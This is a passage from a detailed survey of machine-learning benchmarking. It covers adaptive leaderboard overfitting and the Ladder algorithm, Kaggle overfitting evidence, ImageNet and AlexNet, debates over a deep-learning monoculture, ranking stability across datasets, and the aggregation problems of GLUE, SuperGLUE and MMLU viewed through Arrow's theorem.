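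The proof works by counting how often the record can change. Errors lie between 0 and 100%, so with a step of one point the record can change only about 100 times, however many submissions a team makes. A short list of these changes therefore contains everything the team has learned about the hidden answers. For k submissions and n test examples, a suitable step size keeps the difference between the Ladder's displayed record and the true lowest error within the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). No method can guarantee better than the order of √(log k / n). The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best result so far. Blum and Hardt did not try to provide accurate scores for all the other submissions, because earlier work had shown that no efficient method could do so for very large numbers of adaptive submissions.

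An organiser may not know what step to choose, so the paper also describes a version that sets the step from how much the new submission's errors differ from those of the previous best. On 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, this version produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's, and the few swaps among the top ten were not statistically significant.

The Ladder doesn't show competitors when they have made a small but real improvement. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that if one competitor holds several accounts, the test data needed for the same accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a vulnerability in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small.

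### How much overfitting happened on Kaggle

The attack is a worst case, and most competitors are trying to solve the problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) estimated overfitting in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The researchers used the gap between public and private scores, because competitors saw no private scores until a contest ended. They compared the two scores first for all submissions and then for the top 10%, which competitors had probably tuned most. For the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, they also calculated how large a gap randomly splitting the test data would produce.

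They found little overfitting. In most of the 34 contests, the average gap between public and private scores was within two percentage points, and either score was about as likely to be higher. The five contests with larger gaps had very small test sets or public and private parts that organisers had not split at random. Unusually large gaps were more common than chance alone would explain, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. In a contest run by the insurer Allstate, the top submissions' public accuracy was about one percentage point too high. With that contest's 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public test items, √(k/n) is about 0.64. The formula leaves out a constant factor, but even a fifth of 0.64 would be about 13 percentage points.

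*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, warns, however, that competitors can easily overfit a public leaderboard. It illustrates this partly with the contests that had the largest average gaps, which show that large gaps exist but not that they are common. One clear case comes from a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in particle physics data, where the team leading the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020).

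The effect is generally small, and researchers have offered several compatible explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are in effect running the Ladder themselves. In 2019, Horia Mania and others proposed another explanation, that models resemble one another. If two answer sheets agree on 990 of 1,000 questions, their scores can differ by at most one percentage point, so the second is hardly a separate attempt. The best submissions to the photo contest failed on roughly the same pictures, which fits this explanation. Researchers have also argued that questions with many possible answers leave less room for overfitting than yes/no questions.

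Kaggle's rules may contribute too, because a competitor who overfits the public score risks losing on the private one. Most research benchmarks have no such second test. But the rankings on ImageNet, an ordinary research benchmark, also held up when researchers tested models on newly collected images. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes both results as deeply surprising.

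Test size matters, and Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. Some prominent tests are far smaller. The ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract visual puzzles, had a private evaluation set of 100 tasks, and by 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on it, as *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

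## ImageNet and the field's turn to deep learning

In 2009, Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs meant to cover most English nouns. A yearly contest used part of it from 2010 to 2017. Many researchers credit the 2012 contest with turning AI towards deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Both critics who think benchmarks narrow a field and defenders who think they work treat ImageNet as a leading example.

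### How the dataset and the contest worked

The team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the nouns in a hierarchy, so that "husky" falls under "working dog", which falls under "dog". It gathered pictures for each category from the photo site Flickr and from search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to check which pictures matched their category. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own account, reports that ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. Koch and Peterson point out that the marketplace let researchers pay less than the minimum wage, which some have since regretted, and that a university could not have managed the labelling otherwise.

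Deng remembered critics asking why anyone would attempt thousands of kinds of object when programs could not yet recognise even one reliably (Dotan and Milli, 2020, *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*). The established contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. The ImageNet challenge had 1,000 categories and 1,461,406 images that year, and for its first two years it was a side event at PASCAL VOC.

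The organisers picked the 1,000 categories so that none contained another. The list could include "husky" or "working dog", but not both. In 2011 they added a task that required programs to mark where an object was. They changed 321 categories that year, dropping ones such as "New Zealand beach" that have no clear outline. They changed another 90 in 2012. Each year teams trained their programs on labelled photographs, ran them on new photographs without labels and sent the predictions to a server. The organisers announced the results when the contest closed and invited teams to explain their methods at a workshop. The arrangement was similar to DARPA's speech tests, except that the organisers did not give teams grants.

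Each photograph had a single official label, even if it showed several things. To allow for this, a program could make five guesses, and it was right if the official label was among them:

top-5 error = (1/n) Σ 1[yᵢ ∉ Gᵢ],

where n is the number of test photographs, yᵢ the official label of photograph i and Gᵢ the program's five guesses. The bracket counts 1 if the label is missing from the guesses and 0 otherwise. The allowance did not always help. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a photograph of a dog sitting on a street, for which a program guesses two kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign. All five guesses are plausible, but the program gets no credit if the official label is something else.

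### AlexNet and the switch to neural networks

The winning program's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. The leading programs measured features that people had designed, such as the direction of edges, and passed the measurements to a statistical classifier. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional neural network, which learns small visual patterns from labelled pictures and detects them anywhere in a new picture. Their program, later known as AlexNet, had 60 million adjustable numbers and trained for about a week on two graphics cards.

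AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4% when trained only on the supplied photographs and 15.3% when also trained on extra pictures from the wider collection, according to the official results on the ImageNet website. The runner-up, a group from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. On the supplied data, AlexNet's lead was 9.8 percentage points, or 37% fewer mistakes. With 100,000 test photographs, the standard error is about 0.14 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. AlexNet was also ahead in nearly all categories, according to an analysis on the ImageNet site.

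The runner-up and two other groups, all using hand-designed features, had error rates between 26.2% and 27.1%, no better than the previous year's winner. The comparison is rough because the categories had changed, but it suggests that the older approach had stopped improving while AlexNet made a large gain.

Koch and Peterson call AlexNet nearly identical to LeNet, a network Yann LeCun built in 1989, except that LeNet was much smaller, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers. Graphics cards had made the larger network practical, and ImageNet supplied enough labelled pictures to train it.

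Other teams switched to deep learning within two years. Nobody had entered a deep learning program in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012. Most teams used convolutional networks in 2013, and nearly all did in 2014. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers ended the classification contest. A trained person's error rate on the same task is about 5%.

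Deep networks had already won other contests. Dotan and Milli note that a Swiss team under Jürgen Schmidhuber won four computer vision competitions with deep learning between May 2011 and September 2012, with much less effect on the field. ImageNet was far larger than PASCAL VOC, and the winning margin was hard to dismiss. *Academic competitions* (2023), a survey of contests in science, describes the challenge as a catalyst and test bed for methods it did not bring about. That seems right for the methods, but the speed of the field's switch to them is harder to explain without the contest, because hundreds of researchers saw the same large gap on the same day, on a test they had already accepted.

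### Did benchmarking create a monoculture?

Koch and Peterson place the 2012 contest at the start of what they call a monoculture. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop may produce large harvests but reduces variety. In their account, AI research has similarly concentrated on building ever larger neural networks.

Their argument rests on a distinction between two ways of judging research. In most sciences, researchers decide slowly what matters, through peer review, citation and argument, and they weigh accuracy against other qualities such as simplicity, cost and how well a theory explains things. Koch and Peterson call this organic evaluation. In formal evaluation, a central body chooses one or a few qualities and measures them. Drug trials work this way, and so do benchmarks. Koch and Peterson divide the history of AI into three periods:

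- From 1955 to 1987, rival schools pursued different theories of intelligence and had no agreed way to settle their disputes.
- From 1987 to 2011, DARPA's tests and their successors made accuracy the main standard, and several families of statistical methods competed.
- From 2012 to 2021, deep learning displaced the others.

Benchmarks contributed to the last change through researchers' career incentives. If a paper needs a record score to count as important, a researcher's safest plan is to slightly improve the current best program. After 2012 the best programs were neural networks, and the most reliable way to improve them was to make them bigger. Google and Facebook had the data and computers to do so. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was "the path of least resistance", because the gains were guaranteed, whereas an intellectual breakthrough was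 unpredictable.

Besides conducting 45 interviews, Koch and Peterson analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading conferences. They searched for keywords linked to five approaches to AI and estimated how often papers on each appeared. Deep learning papers multiplied from 2013. The numbers for other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

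These figures show when research narrowed, but not why. They may also exaggerate the narrowing, because "deep learning" covers many different designs. Benchmarks had guided the field for about 25 years before 2012 without producing a monoculture. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each popular at times. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety to small datasets and slow computers, which kept any one approach from pulling far ahead, and to reviewers who still cared about qualities besides final accuracy. For instance, papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave credit to programs that learned from little data. Later papers mostly replaced these plots with tables of final accuracy.

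On this account, benchmarking needed large datasets, fast computers and rich companies before it could narrow the field. A later version of the history, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarking and deep learning as symbiotic. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large neural networks were unusually good at. The networks were also opaque, which made it harder for reviewers to judge them in any other way and so increased the reliance on benchmarks.

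Koch and Peterson credit the monoculture with extraordinary progress, but they consider it unanswerable whether a monoculture builds knowledge better or worse than open-ended research. Researchers at the time disagreed about whether to accept progress without theory. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, accepting an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody could explain why it worked. LeCun replied that avoiding a successful method until there is a theory of it is like looking for lost car keys under the street light because that is where you can see.

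### Values in the choice of test

Dotan and Milli ask what the ImageNet result could have justified, even in principle. Some methods learn well from a few examples but improve little with more, while others start badly and keep improving. Suppose method A names 75% of photographs correctly after training on 10,000 examples and 78% after training on a million, while method B names 60% and 90% correctly. B would win a contest with a million training photographs but lose one with 10,000, so neither result would show which method is better in general.

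ImageNet supplied more than a million photographs and ranked teams by accuracy, regardless of how much data or computing they used. Dotan and Milli argue that deep learning does best under these conditions, and that its victory led people to run more tests under them. The computing behind leading results doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards.

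Dotan and Milli also argue that the choice is partly political. A field that rewards methods needing huge datasets and thousands of graphics cards gives power to the companies that own them, encourages the collection of personal data and uses more energy. A researcher who cares about privacy could reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate method that needs far less data. But ImageNet's conditions would suit someone who already has a million labelled photographs and wants few mistakes. The argument limits what anyone can conclude from the contest, but it doesn't show that the field drew the wrong conclusion for that kind of user.

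Two position papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning make similar criticisms. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, borrow the biological term exaptation, which means that a trait evolved for one purpose later serves another, as when bones that once worked the jaw became part of the mammalian ear. Ideas can also find an unexpected use, but only if someone keeps working on them while their scores are poor. In the late 1990s, support vector machines beat neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, and most researchers moved away from neural networks, which later won. Neural translation programs existed by 1997, but statistical methods dominated for many years after.

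Both examples also count in favour of benchmarks, since neural networks survived the years when they had little support and a benchmark eventually convinced the doubters. Lotfi and colleagues accept this for translation but argue that benchmarks delayed the change. It is hard to estimate how much the field loses in this way, because an idea that everyone abandoned never has a later success that would show its value.

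Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* that a new program often differs from the last one in several ways, so a higher score does not show which difference helped, or why. Diaz-Rodriguez proposes that researchers state an idea about how networks learn, predict a pattern that should appear if the idea is right, and design an experiment to look for it. Such experiments can be small, so a laboratory without large computers can do them. Benchmarks would remain useful for checking whether a finding holds more widely.

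### Do ImageNet's rankings hold on other data?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has given the fullest reply to such criticisms. In an essay for the institute, he lists the common complaints, including narrow goals, gaming, bias and badly paid labelling, and writes, "All of this is true." He then argues that the ranking of models largely carries over from one dataset to another, although accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. He therefore considers the ranking to be a benchmark's main scientific product, and holds that a decade of competition on ImageNet did find better methods.

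Much of the evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which repeated the original procedure for collecting ImageNet's images as closely as possible. The researchers took Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as the old ones, gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions, and assembled 10,000 new test images. They then tested existing models on both sets. With one guess per photograph, the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the old set to 72.2% on the new one, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With five guesses, the best model of 2018 did about as well on the new images as the best model of 2013 had on the old ones.

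Such a drop can have three causes, which Recht and colleagues separate as follows:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

Here L is a model's error, S is the old test set, and S′ is the new one. D and D′ are all photographs of the kinds that S and S′ were drawn from, respectively. The first bracket measures overfitting to the old test set, the second measures the difference in difficulty between D and D′, and the third measures luck in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, luck accounts for about one percentage point at most.

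To choose between overfitting and difficulty, they compared older and newer models. Researchers had tuned the newer ones after many more rounds of feedback from the old test, so overfitting should have made them lose more on the new images. In fact they lost slightly less. A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

A model that scored 60% on the old set would score about 46.4% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%, so the better model's lead grows from 20 points to 22.2. This comparison would miss any overfitting that affected all models equally. But Recht and colleagues recovered almost exactly the original accuracies when they used only the easiest of their new photographs, which suggests that the scores fell mainly because the new photographs were harder. The order of the models hardly changed. The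 largest shifts were among the top models, whose scores were very close. One went from first to third and another from fourth to first.

The new photographs still came from the same website and showed the same 1,000 categories. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed much more in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset of 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each, to match the scale of the contest's training set, but otherwise made it as different as possible. They chose WordNet categories that do not appear in ImageNet, such as "cleats". From LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web, they selected the images whose captions best matched each category's dictionary definition. No person checked the labels, so many are wrong.

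Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs on ImageNot from scratch, from AlexNet to networks published in the 2020s. They allowed each the same amount of tuning, because designs made for ImageNet did not train well on the new data without adjustment. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower, at about 40% for AlexNet and 60% for the best model, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet, but on both datasets the best model was right about one and a half times as often as AlexNet. Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that researchers could have made much the same improvements if ImageNot had been the benchmark in the 2010s. ImageNet's careful labelling may also have mattered less than people thought. Later theoretical work, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that for ranking models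 it is better to collect one unreliable label for each of many pictures than several labels for fewer pictures.

### What stable rankings leave open

Salaudeen and Hardt selected nine successful designs, partly because popular software libraries offered them. A design that did badly on ImageNet in 2013 but might have done well on other pictures had no chance to appear. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) reports an experiment that avoided this bias by training 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks from scratch on several datasets. Networks that made few errors on ImageNet also made few on a set of insect pictures, but they tended to do worse than other networks on pictures of power lines. The researchers could not tune so many networks as carefully as Salaudeen and Hardt tuned theirs, so part of the disagreement may come from poor training.

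Careful tuning doesn't remove the problem. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 models already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on six practical tasks: recognising animals in automatic-camera pictures, eye disease in diabetics, proteins in cells, skin cancer, diseased cassava leaves and types of land in satellite images. On most of these tasks, AlexNet did clearly worse than later networks. But among models with at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet, ten more points on ImageNet came with a gain of about half a point or less on four of the six tasks, about one point on the animal pictures and about three on the proteins.

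Scores on a test can also stop improving because the test is nearly solved, so Fang and colleagues compared their eye disease results with those of a Kaggle contest on the same task. The winning team's agreement score with doctors' grades was 0.936, where 1 is perfect. Fang and colleagues' improved versions of two ImageNet networks reached about 0.89, and the larger network, which was more accurate on ImageNet, did slightly worse than the other. The winning score showed that there was still room to improve, but the gains came from extra data and changes to training that suited eye photographs. Earlier research had found that gains on ImageNet carried over to 12 other benchmarks, but Fang and colleagues point out that all 12, like ImageNet, used pictures collected from the web.

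These experiments support Hardt's reply for photographs from the web and for the large improvements of the early years, but less so for specialised pictures and the small later improvements. Salaudeen and Hardt also limit their own claim, writing that stable rankings do not make a benchmark a valid measure of what a model can do. Hardt adds that the stability does not extend to benchmarks that average many language tasks.

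These results don't answer the arguments of Koch and Peterson, or of Dotan and Milli. ImageNot has a million pictures and ranks models by accuracy, so it keeps the conditions that Dotan and Milli say favoured deep learning. A useful test of their argument would rank methods using small training sets or limited computing. Every experiment described here also compares one image classifier with another, so the results suggest that the winning designs work beyond ImageNet, but can't show that image classification deserved so much of the field's effort. Dotan and Milli mention reasoning about causes and logic as areas where other methods were often stronger. To judge what the field lost by neglecting these areas, someone would need to know what researchers would have achieved there in the same ten years.

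### How ImageNet changed under the same name

During the contest, an ImageNet result usually meant the top-5 error, which allows five guesses per image, on hidden test labels. Most research papers report results on the validation set, a separate group of photographs whose labels anyone can download, and many allow only one guess. AlexNet's 16.4% error in 2012 corresponds to 83.6% accuracy with five guesses, while the version Recht and colleagues tested was 56.5% accurate with one guess on the validation set.

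In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 6% of ImageNet's validation labels were wrong. More often, the official label is only one of several good answers. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that this is true of about 20% of the images. If a photograph shows a desk with a computer on it and the label is "desk", a model that answers "computer" is marked wrong. Once models match the official label on more than 80% of the photographs, many of the remaining errors may be of this kind, and a model can raise its score by learning which object the labellers tended to choose.

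Researchers responded with a new set of labels, called ReaL, for the same validation photographs. Many photographs now have more than one correct label, and a model is right if it gives any of them (*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, 2025). The same model can therefore have two different accuracies on the same photographs. Rankings are again more stable than accuracies. Freiesleben and Zezulka find that models stay in largely the same order whether researchers count only the first guess, allow five guesses or accept several correct labels.

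In September 2019, after public criticism, the ImageNet team announced that it was removing 1,593 of the full collection's 2,832 categories of people as offensive or sensitive. WordNet includes insults and slurs among its nouns for people, and the team had collected photographs for many of them. The 1,000 contest categories include only a few kinds of people, such as "scuba diver" and "bridegroom", so contest scores did not change. The removal does matter to anyone who trains a model on the full collection, because copies from 2011 and 2021 contain different pictures of people.

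## GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU: ranking language models by an average score

The ImageNet contest ranked image classifiers on a single task. In 2018, a year after it ended, researchers released GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which tested programs on nine language tasks and ranked them by their average score. Its successors SuperGLUE and MMLU also averaged scores across many tasks. Researchers have since moved on to harder tests, but many leaderboards still combine scores from different tasks into one number.

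### Nine tasks and one number

Most language programs at the time did one job, such as detecting whether a review was favourable. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to encourage models that could apply what they learned from one task to another. They built it from nine existing English datasets that researchers already regarded as challenging. Two tasks concern single sentences: whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a sentence from a film review is positive. Three ask how close two texts are in meaning. The other four are about inference. In one example, a news item reports that the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve has died of lung cancer, and the program must decide whether it follows that Reeve had an accident. The correct answer is no, even though Reeve did have an accident, because the news item does not imply it.

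Entrants trained their programs on the supplied examples, ran them on the test items and uploaded the answers to a website. If a task had two metrics, the site averaged them first. It then took the plain average of the nine task scores:

GLUE score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) / 9.

GLUE's largest training set had 393,000 examples, and its smallest had 634, too few for a program to learn the task from scratch. The small sets favoured models that had first learned from large amounts of ordinary text and then trained briefly on each task. Google's BERT, one such model, scored 80.2, compared with the best score of 70.0 at GLUE's launch.

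GLUE soon became hard to avoid. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) found in *The Benchmark Lottery* that every paper on improving such models with more than 500 citations used it. They argue that GLUE also favoured transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT, because seven of its nine tasks involve a pair of texts and a transformer can compare every word of one text with every word of the other. Different but equally sensible tasks might have encouraged other designs. However, nobody has repeated those years of research with different tasks, and transformers also had the advantage of being easier to enlarge than the networks they replaced.

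### Passing the human baselines

*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) estimated how much room for improvement was left on GLUE by giving its nine tasks to paid online workers who had seen only brief instructions and 20 examples of each. The workers averaged 87.1. As of 24 May 2019, the best model scored 83.9 and trailed them on six of the nine tasks. By early July, a model called XLNet had reached 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019).

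Much of the last gain in the average score came from one small task, working out what a pronoun refers to, which had 146 test items. Many entrants had given up on it and submitted the more common answer every time, which scored about 65%. Researchers then found a way to generate extra training examples, and the best accuracy rose to 90.4%. A gain of 25 points on one of nine tasks adds about 2.8 points to the average, twice the margin by which XLNet passed the human baseline.

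To replace GLUE, SuperGLUE's makers asked other researchers for task ideas, received about 30 proposals, and dropped those that had licensing problems, were awkward to score or were already too easy. The final benchmark had eight tasks, including the two hardest from GLUE, on which its makers expected the remaining gap between machines and people to be difficult to close. The human baseline was 89.8.

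Models passed this baseline too, about 18 months after the first. Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 89.9 in late December 2020, and a combination of several DeBERTa models had reached 90.3 by 6 January 2021 (He, Liu and colleagues, *DeBERTa*, 2020). *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that a higher average did not mean a higher score on every task. People were still ahead on five of the eight. The combined model's lead came from a reading task with several correct answers per question, on which it scored 76 and people scored 67. Without that task, people would have led by 93.1 to 92.3.

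The human figures are also rough. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that some came from each task's original paper and others from SuperGLUE's makers, and that one estimate was based on 100 test items and a majority vote among five workers. At 90% accuracy, the standard error on 100 items is three percentage points. If all eight tasks had used samples of that size, the standard error of the human average would be about one point, twice DeBERTa's lead.

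Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, recalculated the SuperGLUE results with geometric and harmonic means, which penalise low scores more heavily, and concluded that people were still in first place. However, the ranking changed because they added two diagnostic datasets that the official score leaves out, rather than because they used different means. With all ten datasets, people also lead on the ordinary average, by 89.4 to 88.3. With the official eight, DeBERTa leads on all three means.

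### MMLU and the shareholders

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, is closer to a school exam. It has 14,042 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, including formal logic, business ethics and world history. Unlike GLUE, it was meant for models that answer from a written prompt without first training on each task. In the original study, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44%, compared with 25% for random guessing. In 2023 OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4.

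By then, people outside research were also hearing about MMLU scores. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt writes that technology executives recite their company's MMLU number in presentations to shareholders. A single percentage is convenient because shareholders don't need to know anything about the 57 subjects. Hardt's remark shows that companies thought the number would impress investors, but not that investors relied on it.

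MMLU in turn became too easy. Researchers moved to harder question sets such as MMLU-Pro, which usually offers ten possible answers instead of four, and to broader collections such as Stanford University's HELM, which also records qualities like speed.

### Why an average is a choice

This example compares four models on three tasks. Scores on the first two tasks are percentages of correct answers. The third task, grammar, is scored as a correlation multiplied by 100, as in GLUE, so guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

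| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90 | 86 | 55 | 52 |
| Paraphrase | 85 | 82 | 55 | 52 |
| Grammar | 50 | 60 | 57 | 53 |

If only A and B compete, B has the higher average, 76 to 75. But the grammar task is scored by correlation, which spreads results out more than the accuracy used for the other two tasks. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong sentences, and mistakes spread evenly between them, A's correlation of 50 corresponds to 75% accuracy and B's 60 to 80%. If the organisers used accuracy for all three tasks, A would lead, 83.3 to 82.7.

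One way to avoid the problem of scales is to average each model's ranks instead of its scores. A ranks first in sentiment and paraphrase and second in grammar, so its mean rank is 4/3, or about 1.33. B's is 5/3, or about 1.67, so A leads. Then two more models, C and D, join the ranking. They come last in sentiment and paraphrase, so A and B keep their places there, but in grammar they fall between B and A, which pushes A from second to fourth. A's mean rank becomes (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2 and B's is still 1.67, so B now leads, even though neither model's answers have changed and C and D are clearly worse overall.

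The ranking also depends on how tasks are weighted. GLUE counted each task equally, although its largest test set had about 391,000 items and its smallest had 146. One item in the smallest task affected the GLUE score as much as roughly 2,700 in the largest. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues kept equal weights for SuperGLUE because they had no fair basis for choosing others. Counting every item equally would have been no more neutral, since the largest dataset would have almost entirely determined the ranking.

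### Tasks as voters

The example with C and D is a familiar one in the theory of voting. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings into one can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions:

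- It must work for any set of rankings.
- If every voter ranks X above Y, the result must do so too.
- No single voter may always decide the result.
- The order of X and Y must depend only on how voters rank those two, and not on who else is standing.

Mean rank fails the last condition, and so does HELM's win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. Switching to another voting method, as *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposes, can change which problem arises, but no method based only on rankings can satisfy all four conditions.

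Zhang and Hardt tested this effect on eleven rank-based leaderboards. They ranked the top fifth of the models on each, then used a program to search for the set of weaker models that would change this order most if added. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one top model moved by at least half the length of the list. This is close to a worst case, and models entered for ordinary reasons would usually change the order less. But someone who could choose which weak models to enter might influence the order at the top.

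Adding models to a leaderboard that averages scores, as GLUE does, cannot change the order of the models already on it, so Zhang and Hardt tested such leaderboards differently. They calculated what would happen if some of a task's correct answers were replaced with random ones. Every model's expected score on that task moves towards the level of guessing. The models stay in the same order on the task, but the gaps between them shrink, so the task has less influence on the average. When a program searched for how much of each task to randomise to disrupt the overall ranking most, one of GLUE's 87 models moved about 62 places, although only 11% of all pairs of models changed order. The search could randomise up to about 99% of a task's answers, which is almost the same as removing the task.

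Across the seven score-based benchmarks in the study, rankings were less stable where the order of the models varied more from task to task. If every task gives the same order, changing the weights makes no difference, but a single task would give the same ranking. People combine tasks to learn something different from each, and the more they succeed, the more the overall ranking depends on the weights. This helps explain why the stable rankings of the ImageNet period are a poor guide to tests that average many tasks.

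In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani and colleagues used existing scores to rank 55 models by their average on every possible subset of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three. Ranking by single tasks also produced six different winners. Still, the average rank correlation between one task and the full score was 0.648, which means, ignoring ties, that they agreed on the order of about 82% of pairs of models. Some weak designs never reached the top five in any of the sample combinations the paper lists. SuperGLUE's average could therefore separate good models from poor ones, but which model came first depended a good deal on the tasks included.

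Ranking models by several qualities at once can cause the same trouble within a single subject. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats accuracy, speed and brevity as voters, using HELM's results on MMLU. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote gives no winner. The paper also reports that when models are ordered by their average rank across the measures, adding one model could reverse the order of leading models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

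They also found conditions that prevent such problems. One is that the models can be arranged in a line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure has one best model and its scores fall steadily on either side. A majority vote then gives a consistent order. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they report, or about 41%. Arrow's theorem rules out a method that always works, but organisers can check whether their own data meet such a condition.

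### What a ranking leaves out

Even a stable ranking may be of little help to someone choosing a model. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) uses the economic idea of utility, the benefit a person gets from a product, and treats the leaderboard as a customer who cares only about a model's rank. Real users differ from this customer in three ways.

Users benefit from any gain in accuracy, even one that does not change the ranking. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which a simple word-counting program scores 78%, an older neural network 81% and a large BERT-based model 92%. Many people might want a small, fast program that scores 85%, but its inventor would get little credit on a leaderboard. The score also omits memory use, electricity use and waiting time, which matter to users. GPT-3 set records on several tasks when few laboratories could have run a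 model of its size. Users may also need a model to cope with unusual inputs or to work equally well for different groups of people, and an average over standard test items does not reflect either ability.

People build efficient models anyway because lower costs are valuable in themselves. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT but keeps 97% of its performance. They claim that leaderboards add nothing to this incentive. They want organisers to require figures for size, speed and energy use, and suggest a website where users set their own weights for each measure and see the resulting ranking. A programmer of online games could put speed first, while a researcher whose reviewers expect a record score might care mostly about accuracy. Organisers could build a ranking for a whole group by asking its members how much they would pay to cut a program's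 response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds.

A more radical proposal is to keep the tests and drop the ranking. *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* (2024) proposes this for fairness tests, where a competition to build the "most fair" model makes little sense because a hiring program and a medical one raise different concerns. It recommends carefully chosen collections of benchmarks that show a model's possible harms and the trade-offs between them. Some language benchmarks already gave no total score. KILT, a set of tasks that require factual knowledge, publishes only the results for each task.

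The argument is strongest where no weighting could suit everyone, as with fairness. But a ranking, unlike a collection of separate results, gives competitors a common goal and outsiders an answer they can understand, as the speech tests did. It also commits the organisers to a rule before the results arrive. With 20 separate results and no agreed total, each company can advertise the three on which it does best, and journalists may calculate their own averages. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's adjustable ranking keeps some of these advantages but lacks the single public winner that makes a competition attractive.

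### Do these tests measure general ability?

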